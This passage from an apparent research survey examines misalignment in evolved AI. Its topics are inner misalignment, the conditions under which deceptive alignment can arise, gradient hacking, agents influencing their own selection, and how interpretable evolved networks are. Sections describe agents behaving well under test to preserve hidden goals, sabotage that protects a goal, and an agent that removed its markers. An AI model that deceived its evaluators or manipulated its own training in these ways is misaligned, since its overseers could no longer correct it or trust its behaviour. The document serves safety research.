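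Other measures make the score harder to tamper with. *Progress over Points* (2025) evolves code for training a language model, and its evaluation program supplies its own data settings and loss function, overriding any changes a candidate makes. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that complete rewrites led to more frequent and subtler hacks than local edits, and recommends limiting which parts of a program can change. However, the software has to enforce that limit. In the working-memory search, the evolution program marked the section candidates were supposed to edit but didn't reject edits outside it.

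Another advantage of evolved text is that people can read it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) found that optimised prompts described their reward-hacking strategies in plain language.

When the score is based on human preferences, developers can improve the measure during the search by collecting new judgements on current outputs and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that doing this in *k* equal stages adds βd log k to the true reward under reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay constant and that the distances from successive stages add up. The formula may not hold for evolution, but the procedure would still apply, since people can judge outputs from any source.

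### Where KL penalties stop working

Whether a KL penalty can be used depends more on what is being trained. The penalty compares the trained model's output probabilities with those of an original model, so it requires an original whose probabilities are a sensible standard. Such an original exists when ES adjusts a language model's weights, so a developer can subtract the penalty from each perturbed copy's reward.

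In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the true reward at a given distance, so it didn't repair the measure. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A developer can get a similar effect in any search by tracking an independent measure of quality and stopping when it starts to fall.

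A network evolved from random weights usually has no trustworthy original to stay close to. Evolved code around a frozen model does have an original, but the penalty doesn't measure the code, which is the part that changes. The language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine kept the same weights throughout, so its KL divergence from the original, given the same input, would have been zero for every agent, including the one that removed its markers.

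## Goals that form inside evolved agents

Karl Sims's creatures scored well by falling over, but they had no goals. A more capable agent might choose its actions by working out which ones serve a goal. Even if the fitness measure were perfect, the agent could still pursue something different, which safety researchers call inner misalignment. Their standard example is human evolution, so the problem might be worst in evolved AI. That depends on whether evolution shapes the agent's behaviour directly or shapes a system that learns its behaviour later.

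### How a search selects goals it can't see

The usual account of the problem comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. When a search over systems happens to produce an optimizer, there are two objectives. The search uses the base objective to choose between systems, and the chosen system uses its own mesa-objective to choose between actions:

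θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the system's parameters and π_θ for its behaviour with those parameters. The mesa-objective, O_mesa, affects selection only through behaviour, so if two goals lead to the same behaviour during training, selection can't favour one over the other. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and its behaviour won't show which until it is tested with a door of another colour.

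Evolved AI can be misaligned in this way too, because the argument does not depend on gradients. The base objective can be a fitness function, and Hubinger and colleagues class both genetic algorithms and gradient descent as local search, which improves a system in small steps.

In the human case, the mismatch is between reproduction and the substitutes for it, such as hunger and sexual desire. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that these substitutes save a lot of thinking. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, and pain makes that calculation unnecessary. Early humans also couldn't observe DNA, so they would have needed an inborn model of genetics to have a goal that referred to it. Hubinger and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and don't expect it to hold up under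 close scrutiny.

They also expect varied environments to favour agents that do their own searching. Suppose an environment contains N situations, each needing a different policy, and the outer search has P units of effort to spend. Building an agent that can do x units of its own searching costs f(x). The outer search has to divide what remains among all N situations, whereas the agent can apply all of x to whichever one it meets. The best x therefore maximises

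(P − f(x))/N + x

If f(x) = x² and P is large enough, the best x is N/2, so an agent that faces 20 situations should search ten times as much as one that faces two. This is only a toy model, but it suggests that open-ended search is more likely than a narrow task to produce agents with goals of their own, because it keeps creating new situations.

### An evolved reward

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a simulation in which a substitute goal evolved in agents simple enough to analyze in detail. According to *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993), the agents lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and each had two small neural networks. An evaluation network rated how good the agent's current state was from what it could see and its energy level. An action network chose which way to move. The genome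 fixed the evaluation network for life but set only the starting weights of the action network.

At each time step, the program compared the current state's rating with the previous one. If the rating had risen, learning made the last action more likely, and if it had fallen, less likely. For example, if the evaluation network gave 0.6 to a position two squares from a plant and 0.7 to a position beside it, an agent that moved from the first to the second would receive a reward of 0.1 before it had eaten anything.

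Nobody wrote that reward, and there was no fitness function either. Agents died if they ran out of energy or met a predator, and those with enough energy could reproduce. Their offspring inherited a mutated genome but nothing that the parents had learned. Genomes that rated food highly tended to last, so "being near food is good" evolved as a substitute for surviving and reproducing. If the plants became poisonous, the evaluation network would go on rewarding agents for approaching them until selection changed it. (The agents aren't full optimizers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because they didn't search through plans. The programmers supplied the learning rule and evolution supplied the objective.)

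Populations that could both learn and evolve survived longest. Those that only learned came close, and those that only evolved did much worse. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original work reported no confidence intervals or significance tests and left out many settings. They rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent, stopping when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps:

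| Neural agents | Mean steps survived | Median steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 888 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 799 |
| Random movement | 864 | 766 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 |

Learning and evolution together again did best, but only about 6% better than learning alone, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. The cap of 2,000 steps may have given evolution too little time. The simulation shows that evolution can supply the goals from which an agent learns, but it is weak evidence that those goals help the agent much, even to survive.

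Ackley and Littman also tracked the genes that affected how agents approached food. Early in a run, the genes for rating food stayed much the same across the population while the genes for the initial action weights varied, but later this reversed. They explain that agents at first had to learn to approach food, which required the right goal. Once evolution had made the behaviour innate, the goal mattered less and selection stopped maintaining it. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength.

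If the explanation is right, two agents late in the run could approach food the same way but have different inherited goals. The difference would matter only if their instincts stopped working and they had to learn again. Selection on behaviour can leave other internal differences. *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (2020) describes networks that evolved to find rewards without receiving a reward signal as input. Some had neurons that responded to the sight of a reward, and others seemed to have no such neurons.

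### Whether human evolution is a useful comparison

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution provides almost no evidence about ordinary AI training. Evolution changed genomes, which built brains that then did their own learning, whereas gradient descent changes the network itself.

This affects how to interpret modern people's use of contraception, because no brain learned in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. Pope describes ancestral and modern people as separate training runs of the same learner on different data, so it isn't surprising that they behave differently. On this account, contraception only resembles the failure of a system that behaved well in training and badly after deployment.

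He explains the sudden growth of human abilities in a similar way. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution takes one step. For most of history nearly all of that learning died with the learner, until culture let people pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would move about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is a feared moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its alignment fails to keep up. To reproduce the human version, he argues, a developer would have to do three unwise things:

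- create an inner learner whose objective doesn't mention human values;
- give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer search;
- let it run without supervision.

The human case can be worrying even if Pope's description of evolution is right. If the genome corresponds to the code a developer writes, including the reward function, then people show what a capable learner does with a few crude built-in rewards. Over the past 100,000 years, humans have also gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the same brains and no outside designer to upgrade them. An AI that could keep learning this way might end up in situations very different from those in which its developers checked its goals.

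Quintin Pope's general rule is that an event stops being evidence about AI once we understand the mechanism behind it and know that AI development lacks that mechanism. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this rule would exclude most arguments from past cases. The rule is probably too strict, but its converse is useful. If someone builds an AI that has the mechanism, the human example becomes relevant again.

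Others deny that evolution failed with humans. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of gene copies and puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. It argues that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out. A related defence is that selection only ever favoured particular traits, such as hunger, sexual desire and attachment to children, rather than fitness in the abstract, and that people still have these traits.

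A commenter on the essay replies that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the total population shrinks. Suppose individuals normally leave one offspring each and a new gene raises this to 1.1 for its carriers. As the gene spreads, it also lowers everyone's average number of offspring by up to 0.3. Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene takes over, and the population then shrinks by 20% each generation. By this standard, people who could have more children and choose not to are pursuing something other than what evolution selected for.

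To judge whether AI agents are safe, a developer needs to know what goals they have rather than how many copies they have made. A population of agents that multiplied 10,000-fold would be a success by the number of copies, whatever it did to people. On goals, both sides of this argument agree that people seldom aim directly at genetic fitness.

### When the AI really is evolved

Pope's objection still holds if evolution only sets a network's weights. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, far too few to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one, so it has to specify a brain that learns. Hoy and colleagues, by contrast, used evolution strategies (ES) to adjust each of a language model's 4 billion parameters directly, with no separate learning process between the search and the behaviour it scored. The human example is therefore about as weak a guide to this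 model as to one trained by gradient descent. Inner misalignment is still possible, but for the general reason that the search scores behaviour rather than goals.

The comparison is stronger if the genome is a short recipe for a much larger network. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and suspect that it favours agents that run their own search, since a method for finding good actions takes less space than a list of those actions. They also expect compact goals, such as avoiding pain, to be easier to encode than an accurate model of what selection favours. Evolved weights can also produce a learner if the network has a memory and adapts during its lifetime.

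The disanalogy between human evolution and AI training largely disappears when the AI is itself an evolved learner, so Pope's reasoning becomes a cause for concern. He regards the gap between human values and genetic fitness as a predictable result of optimising on two levels: evolution shapes a learner, which then shapes its own behaviour. Ackley and Littman's agents have this structure, and their inner reward includes nothing about human values.

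However, they don't have the enormous imbalance between learning and evolution that humans have. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version, an agent could repeat each learning step up to 20 times, so one that survived a full 2,000-step trial would make at most 40,000 updates. Pope's figure for a human brain is 30,000 times larger. He adds that one well-known method for training learners used only 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop as on the outer one. An evolved learner could therefore have the wrong goals without any sudden leap in ability, because the mismatch in human values comes from having two levels, while the speed of human progress comes from the imbalance between them.

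Developers can also do things that natural selection couldn't. They can write the inner reward themselves and evolve only the architecture or the learning rule, which leaves them with the familiar problems of reinforcement learning. They can stop a learner partway through its life and examine it. They can also select rewards and behaviour by different standards. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) did this for games in which players' individual interests conflict with the group's. The program copied each player's policy network according to that player's own return, but it copied reward networks according to the whole group's total return. In one version, five players shared a reward network, and because the program paired reward and policy networks at random, a reward had to work for many different policies. This gives a designer separate control over goals, although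 the program still selects rewards by the behaviour they lead to.

### Whether deceptive alignment needs gradients

A misaligned agent that understood its situation might behave well to be kept. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers corner B of a small grid, while training rewards it for reaching corner A. The agent will run five times, and training covers only the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs and to B in the remaining three, it reaches B three times. These totals are the same if an evolutionary program deletes disobedient agents instead of modifying them.

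Selection alone gives the deceptive agent no advantage over an honest one that always goes to A, since both pass. How common each becomes depends on how often variation produces it and on any other effects it has on fitness. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for an agent to choose deception deliberately, and none is stated in terms of gradients.

The agent first needs a goal that extends beyond the next update. Under gradient descent, that means caring about what a slightly altered version of itself will do. Evolution can make this easier or harder. If a program keeps its winners unchanged, an agent with long-term aims has an obvious reason to score well. In ES, each perturbed copy disappears after its test, so it would have to care about what other networks do later, and it would have little influence over them. With Hoy and colleagues' settings, a copy that scored two standard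 deviations above average would pull the central network only a thirtieth of the way towards its own weights. These obstacles offer no protection if the central network already has the hidden goal, because nearly all the copies would then share it and behave well together.

Hubinger and colleagues think long-term goals are most likely when a task requires them, for example when actions in one episode have permanent consequences for later ones. Open-ended worlds in which agents live, store resources and reproduce in one continuous run meet that description.

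The agent must also understand that something is selecting it, and roughly what it is being selected for. It doesn't need to know about the search program. It could learn this gradually, because knowing what scores well improves its score, or infer it from its surroundings, as people worked out evolution. Small evolved controllers have no such understanding. A language model inside an evolved scaffold may have it from the start, especially if it reads its own test results, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

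Finally, the agent must expect the threat to end, either because training will stop or because it can escape. Hubinger and colleagues note in passing that if the threat is never being selected, it ends once the agent is selected. This matters much more for archives than for gradient descent, because an agent admitted to an archive that never removes agents keeps its place whatever it does next. Selection that never ended would remove this assurance, although an agent might still look for a way to escape.

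These conditions are for deception as a strategy. Ofria's organisms behaved differently under test without meeting any of them.

The search method affects what happens to a hidden goal after it forms. Hubinger and colleagues expect a fully deceptive agent's goal to "crystallize", because it no longer affects the score and so little except random drift can change it. The large drift under ES might therefore make a hidden goal less stable, but selection would keep any altered goal that still led to good behaviour in tests.

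### Influencing one's own selection

Gradient hacking is a hypothetical form of deception in which an agent deliberately influences how training changes it. A reinforcement learning agent could avoid certain actions so that training never rewards them. More speculatively, a network might protect its goal by checking whether the goal had changed and performing badly if it had. Moving away from the goal would then raise the loss. However, once the sabotage starts to affect performance, gradient descent can calculate how to weaken it, as it can for any other part of the network.

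Evolution might be easier to hack in this way. If a mutation changes the goal and triggers the sabotage, the offspring scores badly and the program discards it, while the parent survives. No one could tell from the low score alone that sabotage caused it. Suppose one offspring in 1,000 has a changed goal and, independently, one in 1,000 has a mutation that breaks the check that triggers sabotage. Only one in a million has both and can be scored on the new goal without sabotage. Evolution could still produce both changes in two steps, because breaking the check first wouldn't lower the score, but selection wouldn't favour that step. This is a thought experiment, and it assumes an agent sophisticated enough to monitor its own goals.

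Simpler agents can influence selection without intending to. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) describes a simulated world in which 500 agents had to find edible plants among poisonous ones and could decide when to mate. The agents also learned during their lives, with changes in energy as their reward. Because each parent gave a third of its energy to the child, they learned to avoid mating. Adult agents reproduced about once every 3,000 time steps, while the average age in the population was 1,000. After 15,000 steps the population had almost died out.

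The agents disrupted evolution without trying to resist it. They controlled their own reproduction, but the reward they were maximising left out mating, which evolution depended on. Griffioen and colleagues gave mating its own reward, and populations then survived. Even a reward of zero was enough, because nearly every other action used energy.

Learning also protected bad genes from selection. Many agents never learned to avoid poison and survived by doing nothing, which saved energy. In a second world with weaker poison, evolution alone improved the population's diet faster than evolution combined with learning, because learning kept poorly adapted agents alive and so weakened selection on what they inherited. Learned behaviour could also weaken selection on an inherited goal if it made up for the goal's flaws.

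An agent can influence variation as well as selection. Some evolutionary programs let each genome set the size of its own mutations, so a lineage can become less likely to change. Agents that write their own successors have the most direct influence. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent with a hidden goal could write that goal into its child's code, without the elaborate machinery that gradient hacking requires. That system keeps the selection program out of the agents' reach. This safeguard has no exact equivalent in gradient descent, and it is worth keeping even if self-editing agents could improve the selection program.

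### What breeding can do to a disposition

Animal breeding is the best evidence that selection on behaviour can produce a reliable disposition. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia. Experimenters offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it, then bred from the tamest. They didn't train the foxes, so that any tameness would be inherited. The resulting foxes sought out human company.

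Breeding seems to have changed more than outward behaviour. The tame foxes had lower levels of stress hormones than ordinary farm foxes, which suggests they were less afraid and weren't just hiding their fear. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. But selection can strengthen harmful dispositions too. People have bred some dogs for guarding and fighting, and Belyaev's institute also bred a line of aggressive foxes.

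The fox experiment had several advantages that AI developers may lack. Foxes already varied in how much they feared people, and their fear was easy to see when a hand entered the cage. The foxes also couldn't understand the test, so they didn't meet the second condition for deceptive alignment. A population of agents that understood the test would be a much harder case. Tameness is also a modest goal compared with caring about human welfare in unfamiliar situations.

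People have had less success when they relied on an animal's existing habits and released it into an ecosystem they didn't control. Cane toads, released in Australia in 1935 to eat beetles damaging sugar cane, poisoned the native predators that ate them. Planters in Hawaii had earlier released mongooses to control rats, but mongooses hunt by day and rats are mostly active at night, and the mongooses ate the eggs of ground-nesting birds. Nobody had bred or tested either animal for what it would do in its new home, so only the foxes are a test of selection.

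### What behaviour reveals about motives

Selection on behaviour can make bad behaviour rare in the situations the program tests. Even there, a search tests so many candidates that some agents that misbehave may pass by chance. An agent that misbehaves 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests. Out of 1,000 such agents, around 49 would pass, and each would still misbehave 1% of the time. Testing the survivors on new cases would expose most of them.

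Testing an agent on more cases of the same kind doesn't reveal its motives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, in a room with no other way to light it. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can. They would score the same in any number of trials there, but a single trial with the button disconnected could tell them apart. Selection can therefore rule out a motive only if a test makes agents with that motive behave differently and they don't recognise the test.

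Designers would have to think of those tests, and there could be many motives to rule out. If the intended goal took 20 bits to describe, there would be about a million shorter descriptions, and the search might find any of them first. One good test can eliminate many at once, but Hubinger and colleagues expect the task to become exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complex.

They suggest selecting partly on a system's internals as well as its behaviour. Ackley and Littman's design would make this unusually easy, because each agent's goals are in a separate network. A program could check how highly that network rates being near a predator, for example, and not breed from agents that rate it too highly. Most evolved networks don't separate their goals so neatly. Selection on internals would also favour any agent whose bad goals the inspection missed, so the inspection would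 have to be better at finding problems than the search was at producing agents that concealed them.

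## Interpreting evolved neural networks

An evolutionary search program can select agents based on their internals only if it can interpret those internals. Most evolved networks are as hard to interpret as gradient-trained ones, and researchers developed interpretability tools on gradient-trained networks. Nearly all of these tools will run on an evolved network, but they may not find anything a person can use.

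### What each method needs

| Methods | What they need | ES-tuned language model | Evolved network of logic gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, sparse autoencoders, ablation | Activations that a researcher can record and change | Usable | Usable |
| Attribution | Derivatives through the finished network | Usable | Not usable |
| Developmental methods | Earlier versions of the network | Usable if someone kept a record | Usable if someone kept the ancestors |

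Activations are the values that a network's neurons take on a particular input. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from them, such as whether a sentence is in French. Ablation means switching off part of the network to see what changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers try to work out what each feature stands for. They usually train probes and autoencoders by gradient descent, but they treat the activations as fixed data, so it doesn't matter how the network under study was made.

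Attribution estimates how much each part of a network contributed to a difference between two outputs. It multiplies the change in the part's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. This takes much less computation than ablating each part separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on all 26 layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B, which gave 425,984 features. Depending on the example, about 10,700 to 31,100 of these differed between the two inputs. Ablating even 10,700 features one at a time would take 10,700 runs of the model, while attribution approximates the results for all of them with one run on each input and one backward pass.

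Evolution strategies (ES) tune a language model without calculating derivatives, but the model keeps the same layers, so a researcher can still differentiate it afterwards. The output of a logic gate, by contrast, jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope, so a researcher studying a network of logic gates would have to use ablation instead.

Developmental methods compare a network with earlier versions of itself. For example, in *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 numbers. It mastered its training problems in under 1,000 steps but answered almost no new ones correctly for tens of thousands of steps. Its accuracy on new problems then rose suddenly at around step 79,000, but pictures of its activations show orderly patterns forming gradually well before that.

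Evolution can leave an unusually good record of this kind. Every ancestor was a working network, and each differs from its parent by a known mutation. Even an ES run takes little storage, because each update depends only on the random noise and the scores. Hoy and colleagues' first task used 100 steps and a population of 30, so the original model, 3,000 random seeds and 3,000 scores would be enough to reconstruct every intermediate model, apart from rounding errors.

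### Why language models have linear features

Probes and sparse autoencoders mostly look for linear features, which are concepts that correspond to directions in activation space. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) argues that gradient descent is part of the reason language models have linear features. If so, these tools might find less in a model trained from scratch with evolution strategies.

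In their simplified language model, each context *x* has a vector f(x), each possible next word *y* has a vector g(y), and

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Every word stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, as do "man" and "woman". Gender is a linear feature if g(king) − g(queen) points in the same direction as g(man) − g(woman).

Jiang and colleagues' first proof doesn't depend on the training method. It follows from the formula that

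ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose the model has learned that, in contexts that don't indicate gender, the odds of male to female are the same for royalty as for everyone else. The right-hand side must then be the same for both pairs of words in every such context. The two difference vectors can differ only in directions that these contexts don't use. A model trained by ES would have the same property if it had learned the same probabilities.

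This condition is strict, because concepts in real text are rarely so independent, and linear features appeared in Jiang and colleagues' simulations even without it. Their second proof therefore turns to gradient descent. It deals with contexts that settle the gender, where training pushes the probability of the wrong word towards zero. If Δ is the difference vector for a pair of words, and f₁ and f₀ are the vectors of a male and a female context, the loss for that pair is

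exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

If f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (−1, 0), the loss depends only on the first coordinate of Δ. Two pairs of words might start with Δ at (0, 3) and (0, −2), which point in opposite directions. Gradient descent raises the first coordinate of both and leaves the second unchanged. By the time they reach (10, 3) and (10, −2), the cosine of the angle between them has risen from −1 to 0.88, and it keeps rising towards 1. Jiang and colleagues prove the general version for gradient descent on the word vectors, with the context vectors held fixed.

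ES would also move the second coordinate, but at random. Steady movement outpaces a random walk in the long run, so the vectors might still align, but the proof doesn't cover this. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives another reason to think gradient descent matters. In linear models with fixed context vectors, many parameter settings minimise the loss, and gradient descent selects ones whose scores match the log-odds in the data. That resembles the condition in Jiang and colleagues' first proof.

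For now this is mainly a question about future models, because the language models in most ES experiments began with gradient-trained weights and so already had whatever linear features gradient descent had given them. The small integer-weight model in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* is an exception. Sheppard and colleagues point to several studies that found curved structures even in gradient-trained language models, in their activations for counting, days of the week and colours. A tool that looks for straight directions may find such a structure only in pieces.

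A network can also learn to reproduce activations that evolution has found. In *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, Vegesna and Dahal (2025) took an untrained image classifier and, for each training image, evolved its internal activations until they led to the right label. They then used gradient descent to train a larger network to reproduce those activations. This network came close to the accuracy of ordinary training on three standard sets of images, although its internal representations developed differently. The number of distinct solutions grew as they repeated the search. But the network could learn the evolved activations only if the program smoothed them. A search that treats each image separately can find activations that work for one image but have nothing in common with those for the next. Such activations would be useless for interpretability research as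 well as for training.

### Breeding pictures

The most detailed comparison of evolved and gradient-trained internals uses networks that draw pictures. The evolved ones come from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program bred 15 more. Visitors could publish images for others to breed from. Nobody set an overall goal, and people often changed what they were aiming for. Someone might start with an egg, notice that it had begun to look like a teapot, and then choose images that looked more like one.

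A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network generated each image, one pixel at a time. The network takes the pixel's horizontal and vertical position, *x* and *y*, its distance from the centre, and a constant. It outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Its neurons use a mixture of functions, including sine waves and bell curves, which makes some regularities easy to express. For example, a neuron that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1 gives 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If the rest of the network receives *x* only through this neuron, the left and right halves of the image will be mirror images.

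The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, started with very small networks. Its mutations changed weights and occasionally added a neuron or connection, so the networks grew as visitors bred them.

These networks are useful for interpretability because a single picture shows a network's output for every input. A researcher can also map any internal neuron's activation by colouring each pixel according to its value there. Language models have far too many possible inputs for anyone to do this.

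### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues trained new networks to copy three Picbreeder images: a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They first rebuilt each image's evolved network as a conventional layered network that performs exactly the same calculation. They then gave a network of the same shape random weights and trained it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 100,000 steps to match the image's 65,536 pixels. The rebuilt network is one possible setting of these weights, so the trained network was capable of representing the image in the same way.

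The SGD copies produce the same final images as the evolved networks, but the images at their individual neurons differ. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the whole network has only 24 distinct neuron images. The SGD copy has many more, most of them irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers.

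Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and looked at how the image changed. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the SGD copy, changing a weight distorts the skull and nearly always breaks its symmetry. The other two images gave similar results. For example, one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, whereas in the SGD copy, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem. The published examples are the best from each network, but Kumar and colleagues released the complete set.

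"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the SGD copy's internals a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because it splits a single concept into disconnected pieces that repeat the same work, as when separate parts of the network draw the left and right wings of the butterfly. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect one another, such as the apple's size and its stem. The ideal opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network represents each concept once, reuses it wherever it applies, and keeps independent concepts separate. The Picbreeder networks come close to this.

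If fracture gave a language model several separate mechanisms for the same dangerous ability, a monitor on one of them would miss the others. Entanglement would mean that removing the ability could damage unrelated ones. The refusal circuits in *SafeEvo* fit the description of fracture, since they shared only some of their components, though such redundancy can also be useful in a safeguard.

The SGD copy might be well organised in a way that images of single neurons don't show, because linear features are usually combinations of many neurons. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. They redrew the skull copy's activations along their principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, and the activations looked only slightly more orderly. When they changed groups of weights together in random directions, the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the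 copy still fell apart. These results make hidden organisation less likely, but neither test used a sparse autoencoder, which can be used to look for more features than there are neurons.

### How far the skull result generalises

Kumar and colleagues compared only three images in detail, and the networks are very small. The layered version that another group used in a pruning experiment had 5,477 weights, while the language model in Hoy and colleagues' experiment had about 4 billion. Each SGD copy also learned only one image. For a network trained to draw thousands of skulls, learning symmetry once might be easier than memorising every half separately, and Kumar and colleagues mention that more data might remove fracture in this way.

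Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may be fractured too. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 could add both. They argue that more training data may have hidden the fracture without removing it, as with the perfect copy of the skull. That is possible, but it means that correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, so only examining the models' internals could settle it.

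The choice of images also favours evolution. Picbreeder's visitors kept images that its networks had happened to produce, so a compact network is guaranteed to exist for each one. A photograph of a street may have no such network for any method to find.

The evolved networks also depended on people, who chose every parent. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the visitors with an AI model that can interpret images. The model ran 2,000 breeding sessions in each experiment. They measured how well the resulting collection covered a list of 1,824 common objects, and how varied the images were in appearance and in meaning. Higher is better:

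| Who chose the images | Common objects | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| AI model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| AI model with 1,000 assigned personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The version with many personalities nearly matched people on these measures, but 10–20% of its images were unreadable, noisy patterns. People also took larger leaps. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the model reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Earle and colleagues measured the images and their family trees, but not the neurons inside the networks. Changing the weights of the model-bred networks one at a time would show whether tidy internals depend on human taste.

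### More regular networks from gradient descent

Kumar and colleagues didn't claim that gradient descent always produces fracture. Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, have since used it to train butterfly networks with much more regular neurons. They added a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO). It is an autoencoder that has to squeeze each neuron's 65,536-pixel image into two numbers and then rebuild it. Simple, symmetric patterns are easier to rebuild than irregular ones. The main network therefore minimises

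L = L_task + λ · L_rebuild

where L_task is the error in the butterfly, L_rebuild is the autoencoder's error and λ sets the strength of the pressure. For the first 1,000 steps λ is zero, so that the main network can begin learning the image, and it then rises gradually. The autoencoder learns only from the quarter of each neuron's pixels that it already rebuilds best. Otherwise it might learn to accommodate irregular patterns, which would remove the pressure on the main network to change them.

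In the successful runs, many more neurons were symmetric, and some showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. The method worked better from some random starting points than others, and the regular networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The version that compressed individual neurons also produced many near-duplicates. Its network is more regular but not fully unified by Kumar and colleagues' definition, because a unified network would represent each pattern once. Sheppard and colleagues judged the butterfly networks by their neuron images. Sweeping the networks' weights would be a stronger test, since the autoencoder directly rewards orderly neuron images but not meaningful changes when a weight moves.

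Their arithmetic experiment suggests the improvement is more than cosmetic. They trained transformers on half of the 9,312 possible division problems and counted the steps until the model solved at least 99% of the rest. The table below includes weight decay, a standard technique for keeping weights small. In this experiment, the UFO compressed the model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier symbol.

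| Training | Median steps to generalise | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and UFO | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| UFO only | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

These are the best of several versions. A version that compressed individual neurons, without weight decay, succeeded in only one of eight runs. An autoencoder that learned from all the activations, instead of only those it rebuilt best, needed 38,000 steps with weight decay, so the selective learning matters. Sheppard and colleagues have tried the method only on small models.

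### Path, selection or wiring

Gradient descent can produce more regular neurons when something rewards regularity, so open-ended breeding isn't the only way to get them. Breeding may still explain why the Picbreeder networks have them, and any of several parts of that process could be responsible.

Kumar and colleagues emphasise the order in which features emerged. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, and a face-like image with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything like a skull. Later networks inherited this structure and built on it. SGD was trained directly on the finished image, and nothing in that process favoured learning symmetry first.

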